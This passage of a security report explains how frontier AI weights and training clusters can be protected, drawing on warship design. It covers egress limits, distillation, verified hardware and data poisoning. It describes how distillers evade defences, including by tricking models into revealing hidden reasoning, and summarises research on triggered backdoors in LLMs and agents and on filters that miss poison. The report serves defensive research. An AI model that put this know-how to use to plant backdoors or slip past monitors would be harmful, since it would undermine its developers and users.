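Data can also leave on the encrypted drives that carry larger transfers. One 2-terabyte drive a day carries as much data as a 23-megabyte-a-second line, more than a thousand times the 20-kilobyte-a-second cap. The people who check and carry the drives therefore matter as much as the cap does. Engineers might also restrict what leaves the chips themselves, using a secure weight module that never releases the weights. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked building such a module eighth in importance among security projects.

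Anthropic has used egress limits since May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 security standard. Its announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, describes the controls as "preliminary" and gives no figure for the cap. Security systems look for unusual bandwidth use and can block the suspicious traffic. This is less strict than the fixed hardware cap in the draft SL5 standard, because it partly depends on noticing the theft. Anthropic expected its limits to eventually be low enough that removing the weights before someone noticed would be very difficult.

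In its fuller report on the standard, Anthropic called the control experimental and a step towards networks with no outside connection, which it thought might one day be necessary. Imposing the limits had already forced its staff to find out what data was leaving their systems and why. The same report lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to security controls among the work still to do. Exceptions can undo an egress limit much as missing safety doors undid the protection of British magazines. An engineer may have a good reason to request a higher limit for one large file transfer, but that exception may still be in place a year later.

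### Distillation

A rival can acquire some of a model's abilities without taking any weights, by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. AI companies routinely use this technique, called distillation, to make cheaper versions of their own models. It has no good naval counterpart, since an enemy can't reproduce a battleship by collecting the shells it fires.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that by September Anthropic had named seven companies and attributed 151 million exchanges to one Alibaba operation.

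The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made similar accusations in a joint advisory that month. They named six companies and said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies consider distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

A byte limit does little against this. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens, the answers would total 32 gigabytes, less than 2 per cent of a 2-terabyte model. A line limited to 20 kilobytes per second could carry them in about 19 days. The 24,000 accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which is not much for a busy customer.

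The figures show how hard the companies tried but not how much they gained. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses. Brown and colleagues note that in earlier research, models distilled through public access usually fell well short of the original. But a distiller doesn't need a perfect copy and may want only one ability, such as writing code.

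AI companies have several possible countermeasures, but the agencies and ClawBeat describe ways around most of them:

| Countermeasure | How distillers get around it |
|---|---|
| Check customers' identities and block certain countries | Fraudulent accounts, stolen cards and resellers that hide where requests come from |
| Cut off suspicious accounts | Software that switches automatically to another route |
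| Hide the model's reasoning | Prompts that trick the model into writing it out |
| Make answers less useful for training | Quality checks that detect altered answers |

Distillers also spread their requests over several AI companies and cloud providers so that none sees the whole pattern. Sharing information would help, and Anthropic has called for AI companies and governments to act together. Government action has risks, however. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain the Chinese AI industry.

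Removing thinking tokens saves bandwidth and withholds the reasoning that distillers especially want. A company can also keep its strongest model for internal use, which leaves outsiders nothing to distil but loses the income from selling access. If it does sell access, it can't fully control what happens to the answers. Martindale thinks direct attacks may be simple enough to stop, but sees no easy way to prevent a distiller from buying other people's past conversations with the model.

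## Building the barrier from hardware and checked code

A cap on outgoing data protects the weights only if an intruder inside the enclave can't raise it, switch it off or send data around it. The company therefore needs good reason to believe the cap works in every case, including those nobody thought to test.

Navies tested armour by firing at sample plates. A plate in service might still have a weak spot, but an enemy gunner ten miles away couldn't aim at it. An attacker can search a program for a weak spot and then exploit it every time, so passing a sample of tests is much weaker evidence for software than for armour.

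### Why a trained filter makes a weak barrier

Suppose a company trains a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to block outgoing messages that contain pieces of the weights. Nobody can write down exactly what it should block, because a thief could disguise weights as a table of rainfall figures, or encode them in the choice between "big" and "large" in ordinary letters. Without a complete specification to check the classifier against, engineers can only measure how often it catches the disguises they have thought of.

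If it catches 999 disguises in 1,000, a thief who tries 3,000 unrelated ones still has a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one through:

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ = about 0.95.

The company might notice the blocked attempts. But a thief who obtains a copy of the classifier, or trains a similar one, can practise unseen and use each result to improve the next disguise.

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues uses detectors on incoming data, but it backs them with a physically separate staging area. If a detector fails, a bad file gets in, but the separation remains.

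A small fixed mechanism is easier to check. A circuit with 32 input wires and no memory has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, so engineers running a million tests a second could try them all in 72 minutes. With 64 wires, the same test would take about 585,000 years. For anything that large, they need formal verification, in which they state precisely what the circuit or program must do and prove mathematically that it does so for every input, with a computer checking each step of the proof.

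### The reference monitor

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers, and it asked a panel of experts how to make this safe. The panel worried most that a user with a legitimate account would write a program to take over the machine. Its report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), proposed putting the defence into one small part of the system, called a reference monitor.

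The monitor receives every request by a program to use data, a device or another program. It looks the request up in a table, with users and programs down the side and files and devices across the top, and allows the action only if the matching cell permits it. Anderson set three requirements:

- Nobody can tamper with the monitor.
- Every request goes through it, without exception.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

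Commercial systems of the time failed these requirements. On one Honeywell machine, the hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But when a program needed to read a disk, the operating system did so on its behalf with the hardware check off. The operating system itself was unsuitable as the monitor because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to check completely. Test teams had already broken into it several times.

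Anderson concluded that any program that can act without being checked becomes part of the security apparatus. Engineers now use the term "trusted computing base" for everything that a system's security depends on. "Trusted" means only that a fault in one of these parts can break the security, so designers try to keep the base small.

The Weight Enclave follows the same principle by allowing only signed code to run. If someone forgets to sign a program, it doesn't run and an engineer complains. If the enclave instead blocked a list of banned programs, a missing entry could go unnoticed for years.

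A reference monitor isn't a complete defence. Anderson assumed that the system identified its users correctly, that guards and locks protected the building, that nobody could tap the communications and that the hardware worked. He also warned that a programmer could plant a hidden way in while building the software, and wanted vetted staff to write the security parts in a controlled environment.

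### What the seL4 proof covers

The seL4 kernel shows how far formal verification can go. A kernel is the central program of an operating system and controls what all other programs can do. seL4 had 8,830 lines of C code, according to NICTA (2013), the Australian research organisation that developed it.

By 2009 seL4's developers had proved that its C code matched its specification. They later proved that the machine code matches the C code, so users don't have to trust the compiler that translates one into the other. They also proved that the specification enforces security properties such as confidentiality, which keeps one program's data from another. These proofs rule out whole classes of common programming errors, including buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it.

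The proof has limits. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists low-level parts that people have reviewed by hand but not proved, including the start-up code and the code that manages the processor's caches. According to the seL4 website, some properties hold only on certain processors and configurations. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* describes work on a version for multicore processors and on better models of hardware behaviour.

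The confidentiality proof also leaves out timing channels, in which one program passes information to another by changing the speed of something both can observe. How much this matters depends on what the company is protecting. Suppose the enclave sends 1,000 permitted messages a second, and an intruder can encode one bit in each by either delaying it slightly or not. He can then leak 125 bytes a second. At that rate, stealing a 2-terabyte model would take about 500 years, but stealing a 32-byte encryption key would take about a quarter of a second.

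An AI company could plausibly use a kernel like seL4 on the small computer that enforces its egress limit. The kernel's correctness proof wouldn't cover thousands of AI chips, each with its own built-in software, so the company would have to protect those in other ways.

### Protecting the weights inside an AI chip

A server's main processor, called the host, normally loads programs and data onto the server's AI chips. An intruder who controls the host can therefore usually read what is on the chips. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that protect the weights even if the host is compromised.

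At the factory, the maker builds a secret identity key into each chip, along with a key for checking the maker's signature. This hardware is the chip's root of trust. When the chip starts up, it checks the signature on its firmware, the built-in software that operates its other protections. The chip runs only firmware with a valid signature, even if an intruder has full control of the host, and records a hash of the firmware it runs. This process, called verified boot, fails if someone steals the maker's signing key or finds a flaw in firmware the maker has already signed. An attacker who can alter the chip during manufacture can bypass all the later checks, so the draft standard calls for protection against tampering from the design stage onwards.

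The company then uses attestation to check remotely that the chip started correctly. In a typical exchange, another machine sends the chip a random number. The chip returns the number with its recorded hashes, signed with a key that the hardware protects. The other machine checks the signature and compares the hashes with an approved list before it releases the key to the weights. Since the number is new each time, an intruder can't replay an old reply. Attestation identifies the firmware but can't show that it is free of bugs. Anyone who extracts the signing key from one chip could also make a different machine pass as that chip.

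Once the chip has the key, it must close its memory to the host, decrypt the weights, run the model, encrypt the results and reopen the memory, in that order. The host can pass on the encrypted results but cannot read them. If the chip reopens its memory too soon, the host can copy whatever is still unencrypted.

A large model is spread over many chips, which constantly exchange data. Each chip encrypts what it sends, and the receiving chip decrypts it and checks that nobody has altered it. Someone who taps the cable can still see when the chips communicate and roughly how much they send, but can read the data only by getting into one of the chips or finding an unencrypted link.

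The chip also checks a signature on every program before running it, which keeps out software the company hasn't approved. But an intruder may be able to combine approved programs to do harm. Suppose one program selects a block of weights and another reports the total of any block it's given, perhaps to detect faulty memory. A single total reveals almost nothing, but an intruder who controls the host can request the totals of weights 1 to 1,000 and weights 1 to 999, then subtract to get weight 1,000. He could copy the whole model by repeating this, though the egress limit would still slow him down.

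Thiergart and colleagues found no current chip with a mechanism to prevent such combinations. They suggest two remedies:

- The firmware could run programs only in an approved order. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, works this way.
- Engineers could merge many small operations into one large program and verify that it leaks nothing as a whole. This needs no help from the chip maker but may mean more work for the company.

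They leave open whether either remedy would work for training, or for research into a model's inner workings, where people often want to run something new.

### Decisions that need two people

A signature check can't show whether a colleague has a good reason to copy the weights to another building. The draft standard requires two people for such decisions. Each should examine the request separately, and the system releases the key only after both approve.

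As with layers of alarms, the second check helps most if its mistakes are independent of the first's. Two people who each miss one bad request in ten would then both miss only one in a hundred, but this benefit disappears if they collude. The American government's security controls, on which the draft builds, suggest rotating the duty to make collusion harder.

AI agents create a newer problem, because Gekker and colleagues warn that two agents trained on similar data are likely to share blind spots, and an input that fools one may fool the other. If both always make the same mistakes, the company is back to missing one bad request in ten. Gekker and colleagues therefore recommend human review, limits built into hardware, or formal verification rather than a second AI agent. Human review doesn't fully solve the problem either, since agents can produce so many requests that tired reviewers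 start approving them without reading. Gekker and colleagues therefore want reviewers to see quickly what could go wrong with each request.

### Erasing the keys when someone opens the case

An attacker with physical access may ignore these checks and open the chip. The weights must be unencrypted inside the chip during calculation, so Thiergart and colleagues want tamper protection around the computing cores and memory as well as the key store. Sensors monitor for signs of intrusion, and the chip can erase its keys and any unencrypted data if they detect any.

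When *Lion*'s crew flooded a magazine at Jutland, they gave up the ammunition to save the ship. Erasing a chip does less harm because the company can reload the weights from a backup. But an attacker who can't steal a model might set off the sensors to halt a training run. The sensors also have to detect very skilled attackers. Gekker and colleagues say the current American standard for tamper-resistant devices, FIPS 140-3, is a useful foundation, but its designers didn't explicitly consider attacks by states.

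### Three designs compared

Chip makers already sell part of this protection as trusted execution environments (TEEs), the isolated areas of a processor that confidential computing relies on. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) tested a cheaper measure that scrambles the position of the weights in a chip's memory. Gekker and colleagues describe a more ambitious device, the secure weight module, which nobody has built yet.

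| | TEEs on today's AI chips | CloakLM | Secure weight module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Hardware controls access to the chip's memory and encrypts traffic with the host | Software scatters the weights around the chip's memory | A single-purpose device stores the weights and runs the model |
| What has to work | Dozens of hardware and software components | The host, its operating system and its drivers | Mainly the device itself |
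| Physical attack | Outside the makers' threat models | Makes stolen data harder to reassemble | The device should resist it |
| Slowdown | About 10 to 20 per cent more delay | None measurable in normal running | Target of under 10 per cent |
| Status | On sale | Research prototype | Probably several years away |

#### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is useful against an intruder who controls the server's ordinary software, or a cloud company administrator who wants to look at a customer's model. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked wider use of TEEs fourth in importance among security projects.

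Work published in 2026 identifies several weaknesses for a company defending against a state. According to Thiergart and colleagues, memory isolation and code checks on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on a trusted execution environment (TEE) in the main processor. The main processor is therefore part of the trusted computing base, and a flaw in it could expose weights on the AI chip. Ascend-CC avoids this dependence by letting the AI chip control its own memory.

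Jain and colleagues point out that the weights sit unencrypted in a GPU's main memory even when its TEE is on. The hardware controls who can read that memory, but someone who bypasses those controls with a probe can recover the weights. Encrypting the memory would slow the chip too much, because the chip rereads the weights for every step of an answer.

The largest protected area that Jain and colleagues describe is a single rack of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin machines, and the TEE doesn't encrypt traffic between racks. A frontier training run uses many racks, so the company would have to protect the links between them separately. One machine without a TEE also breaks the guarantee for the whole group.

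#### Scrambled memory

CloakLM is designed to defend against an attacker outside the server's own software, such as another customer in the same data centre. The software that runs a model normally places the weights in large unbroken blocks, which makes them fairly easy to reassemble from a raw copy of the memory. CloakLM shuffles the order of the model's layers, scatters the pages of memory that hold them, and sends dummy traffic between host and chip when the connection is idle.

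Jain and colleagues tested the defence on models with 8 billion to 30 billion weights. On the smallest, it cut the share of memory in unbroken runs from 91 per cent to 2 per cent. In about eight hours, they could reassemble up to 11 gigabytes of a model from raw memory without the defence, but not even 64 megabytes with it. The defence added about nine seconds to the start-up of the 8-billion-weight model and caused no measurable delay after that.

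They also simulated an attacker who records traffic on the connection and uses the recording to reconstruct a small classifier. The copy was right about 90 per cent of the time without the defence and about 50 per cent, no better than chance, with the layers shuffled. The classifier was much simpler than a chatbot, and software simulated the recording device.

The dummy traffic raised the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to over eight minutes. At eight minutes per 48 gigabytes, copying a 2-terabyte model would still take less than six hours, so the protection depends mainly on how hard it is to reassemble the pieces. Jain and colleagues hope to make reassembly cost more than training a new model, but an eight-hour test of one reassembly method can't show that. A state could work on the stolen copy in its own facilities for months.

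The scheme also depends on the host being secure, because anyone who takes over the host can read the map showing where each piece is. Unlike a reference monitor, CloakLM does not block any requests. Jain and colleagues present it as an addition to TEEs that makes attacks harder.

#### The secure weight module

The secure weight module would make the trusted computing base small enough that engineers might be able to verify it. The module would contain only fixed circuits for the operations a model needs, with no operating system, drivers or general-purpose instructions. The weights would sit in a store that the company can write to only once. Questions, intermediate results and answers would use a separate memory, and the fixed connections between the two would be designed to stop any weights from leaking across. An independent circuit would check that the device performed only valid operations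 and raise a fault if it didn't.

Companies already use tamper-resistant devices to hold encryption keys, but those contain fairly simple circuits. The module would need the power of a full AI chip inside a sealed case. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates from leading firms that tamper resistance against states would take 18 months to four years to develop, and the company would also need the rest of the device.

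The barrier's interface is a harder research problem. Cryptographers spent decades working out which operations a key-holding device can safely offer, and nobody has done the same for AI models. Every answer reveals a little about the model, and a rival can still train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Designers might limit the detail in each answer or add a little random noise, but either would make the service slightly worse for customers.

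The module would also protect only finished models, because training changes the weights constantly. A company that replaces its model every few weeks would need a safe way to load new weights into the store or a supply of new devices. Fixing the firmware is also awkward, because each update changes the hashes that attestation checks. The company has to update its list of approved hashes without leaving the device vulnerable in the meantime.

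### Proving that an egress limit holds

Gekker and colleagues propose formally verifying network equipment to prove that a machine or an AI agent can't send out more than a fixed amount of data.

Let *L* be the daily limit in bytes and *c* the number of bytes sent so far that day. When a message of *n* bytes arrives, the device sends it only if

*c* + *n* ≤ *L*,

and then adds *n* to *c*. Otherwise it blocks the message and leaves *c* alone. At the start of the day *c* is zero, which is within the limit. If *c* is within the limit before a message arrives, it is still within the limit afterwards, because the device either blocked the message or had already checked the new total. The total therefore never exceeds *L*, whatever messages an intruder sends and in whatever order.

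This proof uses ordinary arithmetic, but a real counter has a fixed number of bits. A 32-bit counter goes back to zero after about 4.29 billion. Suppose the limit is 4 billion bytes, the device has already sent 3.9 billion, and an intruder tries to send a 500-million-byte file. The total would be 4.4 billion, but the counter would show about 105 million, and the device would send the file. Engineers would catch this mistake if they proved the property for the machine code, as the seL4 developers did, instead of for an idealised description.

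A correct proof of the code can still rest on an incomplete specification. If the count returns to zero when the power fails, an intruder who can restart the device gets a new allowance each time. The specification must require the count to survive a restart. It must also define what starts a new day, or the intruder could get another allowance by changing the clock.

Engineers can verify the isolation of a network in a similar way. They specify that machine A may reach machine B but not machine C, and a program checks the settings of every switch for a route from A to C, including indirect routes through other machines. The proof covers only the connections in the network plan, so someone still has to inspect the building for cables that aren't on it.

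An AI company that runs its own models internally can inspect everything that crosses its network. This gives it an advantage over a cloud provider, which has to respect its customers' privacy.

### When AI writes the proofs

Formal verification used to be impractical for most software because few engineers could do it and it took an enormous amount of labour. Gekker and colleagues think AI coding agents could make it much cheaper, but they don't present this as a measured result. One of the paper's contributors co-founded a company that makes tools for overseeing AI agents. The paper discloses that this company could benefit if people adopt the paper's recommendations, which include formal verification.

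The argument is still good, because the company doesn't need to trust the AI that writes a proof. A small, conventional program can check the proof, and the check fails if any step is wrong. With a trained filter, the company has to rely on the model's judgement each time.

If proofs took less work, verified software would also be easier to maintain. When engineers change the code, they may have to repair the proof, and if that takes months, they will be tempted to put off a security fix. Gekker and colleagues suggest that when an AI agent rewrites a program to run faster, tools could also prove that the new version behaves exactly like the original.

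People still have to read the specification, because an agent could write a valid proof of the wrong property, such as that the device never exceeds its limit on weekdays, and the checker would accept it. A specification may be a page long when the code behind it runs to thousands of lines, so two reviewers can read it much more closely than they could read the code.

Verifying the barrier doesn't prove anything about the model inside it, because nobody has a precise definition of honest or harmless behaviour to check billions of weights against. A verified device could guarantee that no more than 100 megabytes leave the building in a day, but it couldn't determine whether those megabytes contained sound research or code with a deliberate flaw.

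## Protecting the training cluster

The computers that train an AI company's models are hard to protect for much the same reasons as a warship's engines. A crew can keep a magazine shut for most of a voyage, but the engines have to keep running at sea. Boilers and turbines also fill far more of the hull than ammunition does, and a crew can't seal them in, because the boilers need air and fuel and the turbines drive long shafts that pass through the hull to the propellers.

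### Alternating boiler and engine rooms

In a steamship the boilers make steam and the turbines use it, so losing either stops the ship. If all the boiler rooms lie next to each other, one torpedo can flood most of them. During the First World War, engineers developed the unit system, which divides the machinery into groups, each with its own boilers and turbines. In many ships, pipes joined the groups so one group's boilers could feed another's turbines.

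A torpedo of the Second World War typically blew a hole 35 feet long and could weaken the walls between compartments over twice that length. It usually flooded two compartments and sometimes three, so the damage also depended on the length of each room. According to Naval Gazing's *Survivability* (2018), the designers of *Iowa* first planned four machinery rooms, each 64 feet long, with two boilers and a turbine in each. A torpedo that hit the wall between two of them would have flooded 128 feet of the ship and half its machinery. The designers switched to alternating boiler and engine rooms of 32 feet each, so that the same hit would flood one of each, a quarter of the machinery.

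*Iowa* gained only a little weight from the change, but the unit system could add much more. When the Royal Navy adopted it in the later *Leander*-class cruisers of the 1930s, the machinery spaces grew by 8 feet. The belt had to grow by 57 feet to cover the boilers, and the designers widened the hull by 20 inches to keep the heavier ship stable.

Dividing the machinery also helps only while the walls stay watertight. American designers kept pipes and cables above the waterline where they could, but a propeller shaft has to pass through the walls low down. When a torpedo hit the British battleship *Prince of Wales* off Malaya in 1941, it bent a shaft that was still turning, and the shaft tore open its own seals. The hole was large enough for a diver on a recent survey to follow the shaft from outside the hull to the engine room.

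### What a cluster needs from outside

Weights are a file, but a training cluster is a site. A rough calculation shows how large it might be. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of text. A model with a trillion weights, trained on 20 tokens per weight, therefore needs

6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, finishing training in 90 days takes about 15,000 chips. At two kilowatts each, including cooling, they draw around 30 megawatts. A company that wants a bigger model, or wants it sooner, needs more chips and power.

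Power and cooling enter through the walls, and Thiergart and colleagues require every duct, pipe and cable opening to leave no gap in the secure perimeter. They also want equipment that smooths the power supply, so that nobody can learn about the computing inside from fluctuations on the line. They haven't settled how to separate power, cooling and fire suppression shared by several secure areas. A shared cooling system links those areas, much as *Prince of Wales*'s shaft linked compartments that the walls were meant to separate, so cooling could fail in all of them at once.

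Spare parts, training data and new code also have to come in, and each delivery is a chance to bring in something harmful.

### Stopping a run

A physical attack is the crudest way to stop a cluster. In March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (2026). The strikes disrupted the power supply and set off the fire-suppression systems, which caused water damage. In October Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centres belonging to the Russian company Yandex, whose supercomputers used American-designed chips that Russia can't easily replace.

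Data centres are large, immobile and hard to hide, and a room built to keep out spies won't necessarily withstand a drone. This may be why the experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted put a government strategy at the top of their list, ahead of any technical project. The strategy would aim to deter states from stealing or sabotaging important AI systems.

An attacker might instead target the cluster's power supply. ServerNews' *ЦОД как оружие* (2026), a Russian trade report, describes Bit2Watt, an attack that Chinese security researchers devised to show how someone could misuse cloud AI services to cause blackouts or damage equipment. An outsider couldn't launch such an attack from an enclave that accepts only signed code, but might be able to launch it from a commercial data centre on the same grid.

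Companies sometimes stop their own training runs because of security concerns. *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* (Deutscher, 2026) reported one such case in August. An attacker who can leave convincing signs of an intrusion may therefore be able to halt a run without touching the cluster.

A cluster also stops more easily than a ship. The chips usually work in step, each waiting for the others' results before the next change to the weights, so a failure in one hall can hold up the rest. As on a warship, the company can give each part of the cluster its own power and cooling, with cross-connections between them. If one part fails, engineers reload the last saved weights and continue training more slowly on the remaining parts. This requires extra equipment and a larger building to guard.

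### Corrupting a run unnoticed

The chips pool their results, so wrong numbers from one machine can spread through the whole model. A large error shows up as a sudden drop in the model's performance, but a small one may look like ordinary variation.

Bad training data can also make a model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models that differed only in whether some of their data was corrupted. They measured the damage, Δ, as the relative increase in perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text. It roughly followed

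Δ ≈ *C* × ε^*a*,

where ε is the share of bad data. Halder and colleagues prove that if everything in training responds smoothly to a little bad data, *a* should generally be 2, so that halving the share quarters the damage. Their measured exponents weren't whole numbers. They suggest that the cause is the way language data carries information in rare, extreme examples. Training can play down such examples, which loses information, or give them full weight, which gives the poison more influence too.

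They solved this exactly for a much simpler statistical model, in which a number *q* sets how rare the extremes are. The exponent is 2 − 2/*q* when data is plentiful and *q*/(*q* + 2) when it is scarcer relative to the size of the model. If *q* is 4, cutting the share of bad data a hundredfold cuts the damage a thousandfold in the first case but only about 22-fold in the second. In both cases the share of bad data determines the damage, so a saboteur who wants to make a model generally worse has to supply more bad data as training sets grow.

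### A few hundred documents

Planting a backdoor that waits for a trigger seems to work differently. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many poisoned documents it takes. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text.

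With 250 poisoned documents in their training data, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, but with 100 they didn't. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and this didn't protect them. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training data.

Gibberish is easy to teach, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the gibberish result doesn't prove 250 documents could teach a frontier model a behaviour as complex as stealing data.

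A follow-up in October 2026 filled part of this gap. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of them poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The table shows the share of test prompts on which the finished agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts.

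| Model size (weights) | Trigger that occurs naturally in a user's files (%) | Rare string that the attacker must insert (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 10.5 |

The agents almost never produced the command without the trigger. The poisoned models also did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests (58.5 against 58.3 per cent for the largest model), so a company that tested only for ability would not have noticed the poisoning.

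But this took far more poison than the gibberish did, since a share of 0.1 per cent is roughly 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, the rare string worked on 1.4 per cent of prompts, compared with 20 per cent in the matching run with the full amount. They trained only one model at each of the lower levels and didn't try fewer documents with the more effective trigger.

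An attacker also has to get the documents into the training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often text planted in public comment sections would get through, using simulated comments to avoid harming real sites. About 3.4 per cent of crawled pages had comments, 72 per cent of the planted text survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of that passed the usual quality filters. Together these give a success rate of 0.13 per cent, so an attacker would have to try nearly 200,000 pages to place 250 documents. Online adverts didn't work at all, because crawlers don't pick up their text.

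The studies disagree about whether larger models are more at risk. Graf and colleagues tried to make models favour one company over a competitor, and found that later training removed more of the effect in larger models. About 40 per cent of the effect remained in the smallest, and less than 15 per cent in the larger ones. Hu and colleagues found the opposite for commands. Both studies used models far smaller than frontier models, so a company can't rely on either trend.

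Later stages of training also need guarding because their data sets are much smaller. In *PoisonForge* (2026), ten poisoned examples made up 1 per cent of such a set. The attack succeeded 39 per cent of the time on average across 12 models, and its best configuration succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time on 11 of them.

### Screening what comes in

The draft SL5 standard requires outside data to pass through a staging area before it reaches the cluster. Thiergart and colleagues treat poisoned text as a kind of malicious code and apply stricter checks to training data than to less risky material. If the automated tools flag more than people can review, the reviewers can check a sample. Reading the 20 trillion tokens in the example above would take one person about half a million years of full-time work at 250 words a minute.

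The filters therefore have to be very good. If an attacker gets 10,000 poisoned documents into the staging area, a filter that catches 97 per cent still lets through 300, enough for the gibberish backdoor. Current filters catch a far smaller share when the poison looks like ordinary text. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested filters on 100 poisoned examples hidden among 5,040 clean ones. Most of the filters found none of the poisoned examples, and even the best missed the majority.

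Knowing the attack may not be enough either. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that poisoned data can survive filtering, in experiments that included defenders who knew exactly how the attack worked and what it targeted. *TraceGuard* (2026) made some progress on captioned image datasets, suppressing a range of attacks by looking for patterns that many examples share. The paper describes the method as useful but not a guarantee.

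Since reliably detecting poisoned data is still an open problem, Thiergart and colleagues ask companies to invest in research on it. They also want companies to record which version of the detector screened each piece of data, so that they can rescan old data when a better detector arrives. Rescanning might reveal poison only after a model has learned from it, but the company would at least know which models to distrust.

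The company can also favour trusted sources over anonymous web text, as Hu and colleagues recommend, though it will lose some data. They also recommend checking an agent's actions before it carries them out, which helps after training even if poisoned data got into the training set.

### Parts and code from suppliers

A chip that someone altered at the factory brings its fault inside the cluster's defences. To prevent this, Thiergart and colleagues mostly apply existing US government guidance. The company keeps an inventory of its suppliers, extends its security requirements to their subcontractors, and buys critical parts from more than one source where it can. It X-rays important components and tests their materials and electrical behaviour. Before accepting a delivery of AI chips, it tests a sample to check that the chips block the host computer's access to their memory and reject unsigned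 code.

Sampling works well if an attacker altered every chip and the tests can detect the change. It is weaker against a few altered chips. If one chip in 1,000 is bad, a random sample of 500 has only a 39 per cent chance of including any:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ = about 0.39.

A sample of 3,000 raises this to 95 per cent. But a chip can pass every test and still contain a circuit that activates only on a particular input, much like a backdoor in a model. The American government runs a programme of trusted chip factories, but private companies can use it only when they are working on a government contract. Buying from several suppliers is also difficult, because few factories can make advanced AI chips.

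Software changes much more often than hardware. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, list a supply-chain attack on LiteLLM, a widely used package for connecting programs to AI models, among the incidents from a few weeks in November. The signing rule gives engineers a chance to catch malicious code before it runs in the enclave, but it won't help if they sign a package just because everyone else uses it.

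### One building or several

The draft standard's one-building rule for Weight Enclaves would barely limit the run in the example, since a single building could probably hold 15,000 chips. The rule becomes a problem when a company's largest run needs more space or power than one building can provide.

Sites that train one model together have to keep exchanging weight updates. For a trillion weights, one full exchange is 2 terabytes. If the 90-day run makes a million updates, about one every eight seconds, each site has to send roughly 250 gigabytes a second. An egress limit of 20 kilobytes a second is more than ten million times too slow. Even if engineers compressed the exchange a thousandfold, the limit would still be more than ten thousand times too slow.

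The sites could exchange the data on encrypted drives if they did so far less often. Thiergart and colleagues give a speculative example in which sites swap their updates once a day during reinforcement learning, the stage where a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. Each site can spend most of the day producing and scoring attempts by itself, and its update would fit on one or two drives. But the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and the draft doesn't establish that the result would be as good.

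Better training methods may reduce the traffic. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expected advances in distributed training to let many data centres act as one. To let inspectors check that a country wasn't secretly training a large model, they also proposed limiting the connections between groups of perhaps 128 chips, so that answers could pass but training updates couldn't. An egress limit on a Weight Enclave likewise stops the company that owns it from sending training updates out.

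Shrinking the updates to fit under the limit could expose the model to theft. A finished model is its starting weights plus every change made since, so someone who knew the starting weights and recorded all the sites' updates could in principle rebuild it. The company would then depend on encryption, and Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that even several encryption devices in a row can make a long-distance link safe from a state.

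More sites also give an attacker more places to interfere. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) studied reinforcement learning shared among participants, some of them malicious. On a model with 3 billion weights, some attacks succeeded more than half the time after 20 rounds, although one aimed at code failed. A company should be able to trust its own sites more than it could trust strangers, but an intruder who controlled a site could send the same kind of bad update.

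Ship designers accepted a longer armour belt so that one hit wouldn't stop the engines. The draft standard instead calls for a small protected area, so a single fire or drone strike could stop a training run. That seems reasonable for a company that fears theft more than interruption, partly because it can restart an interrupted run.

### Backups

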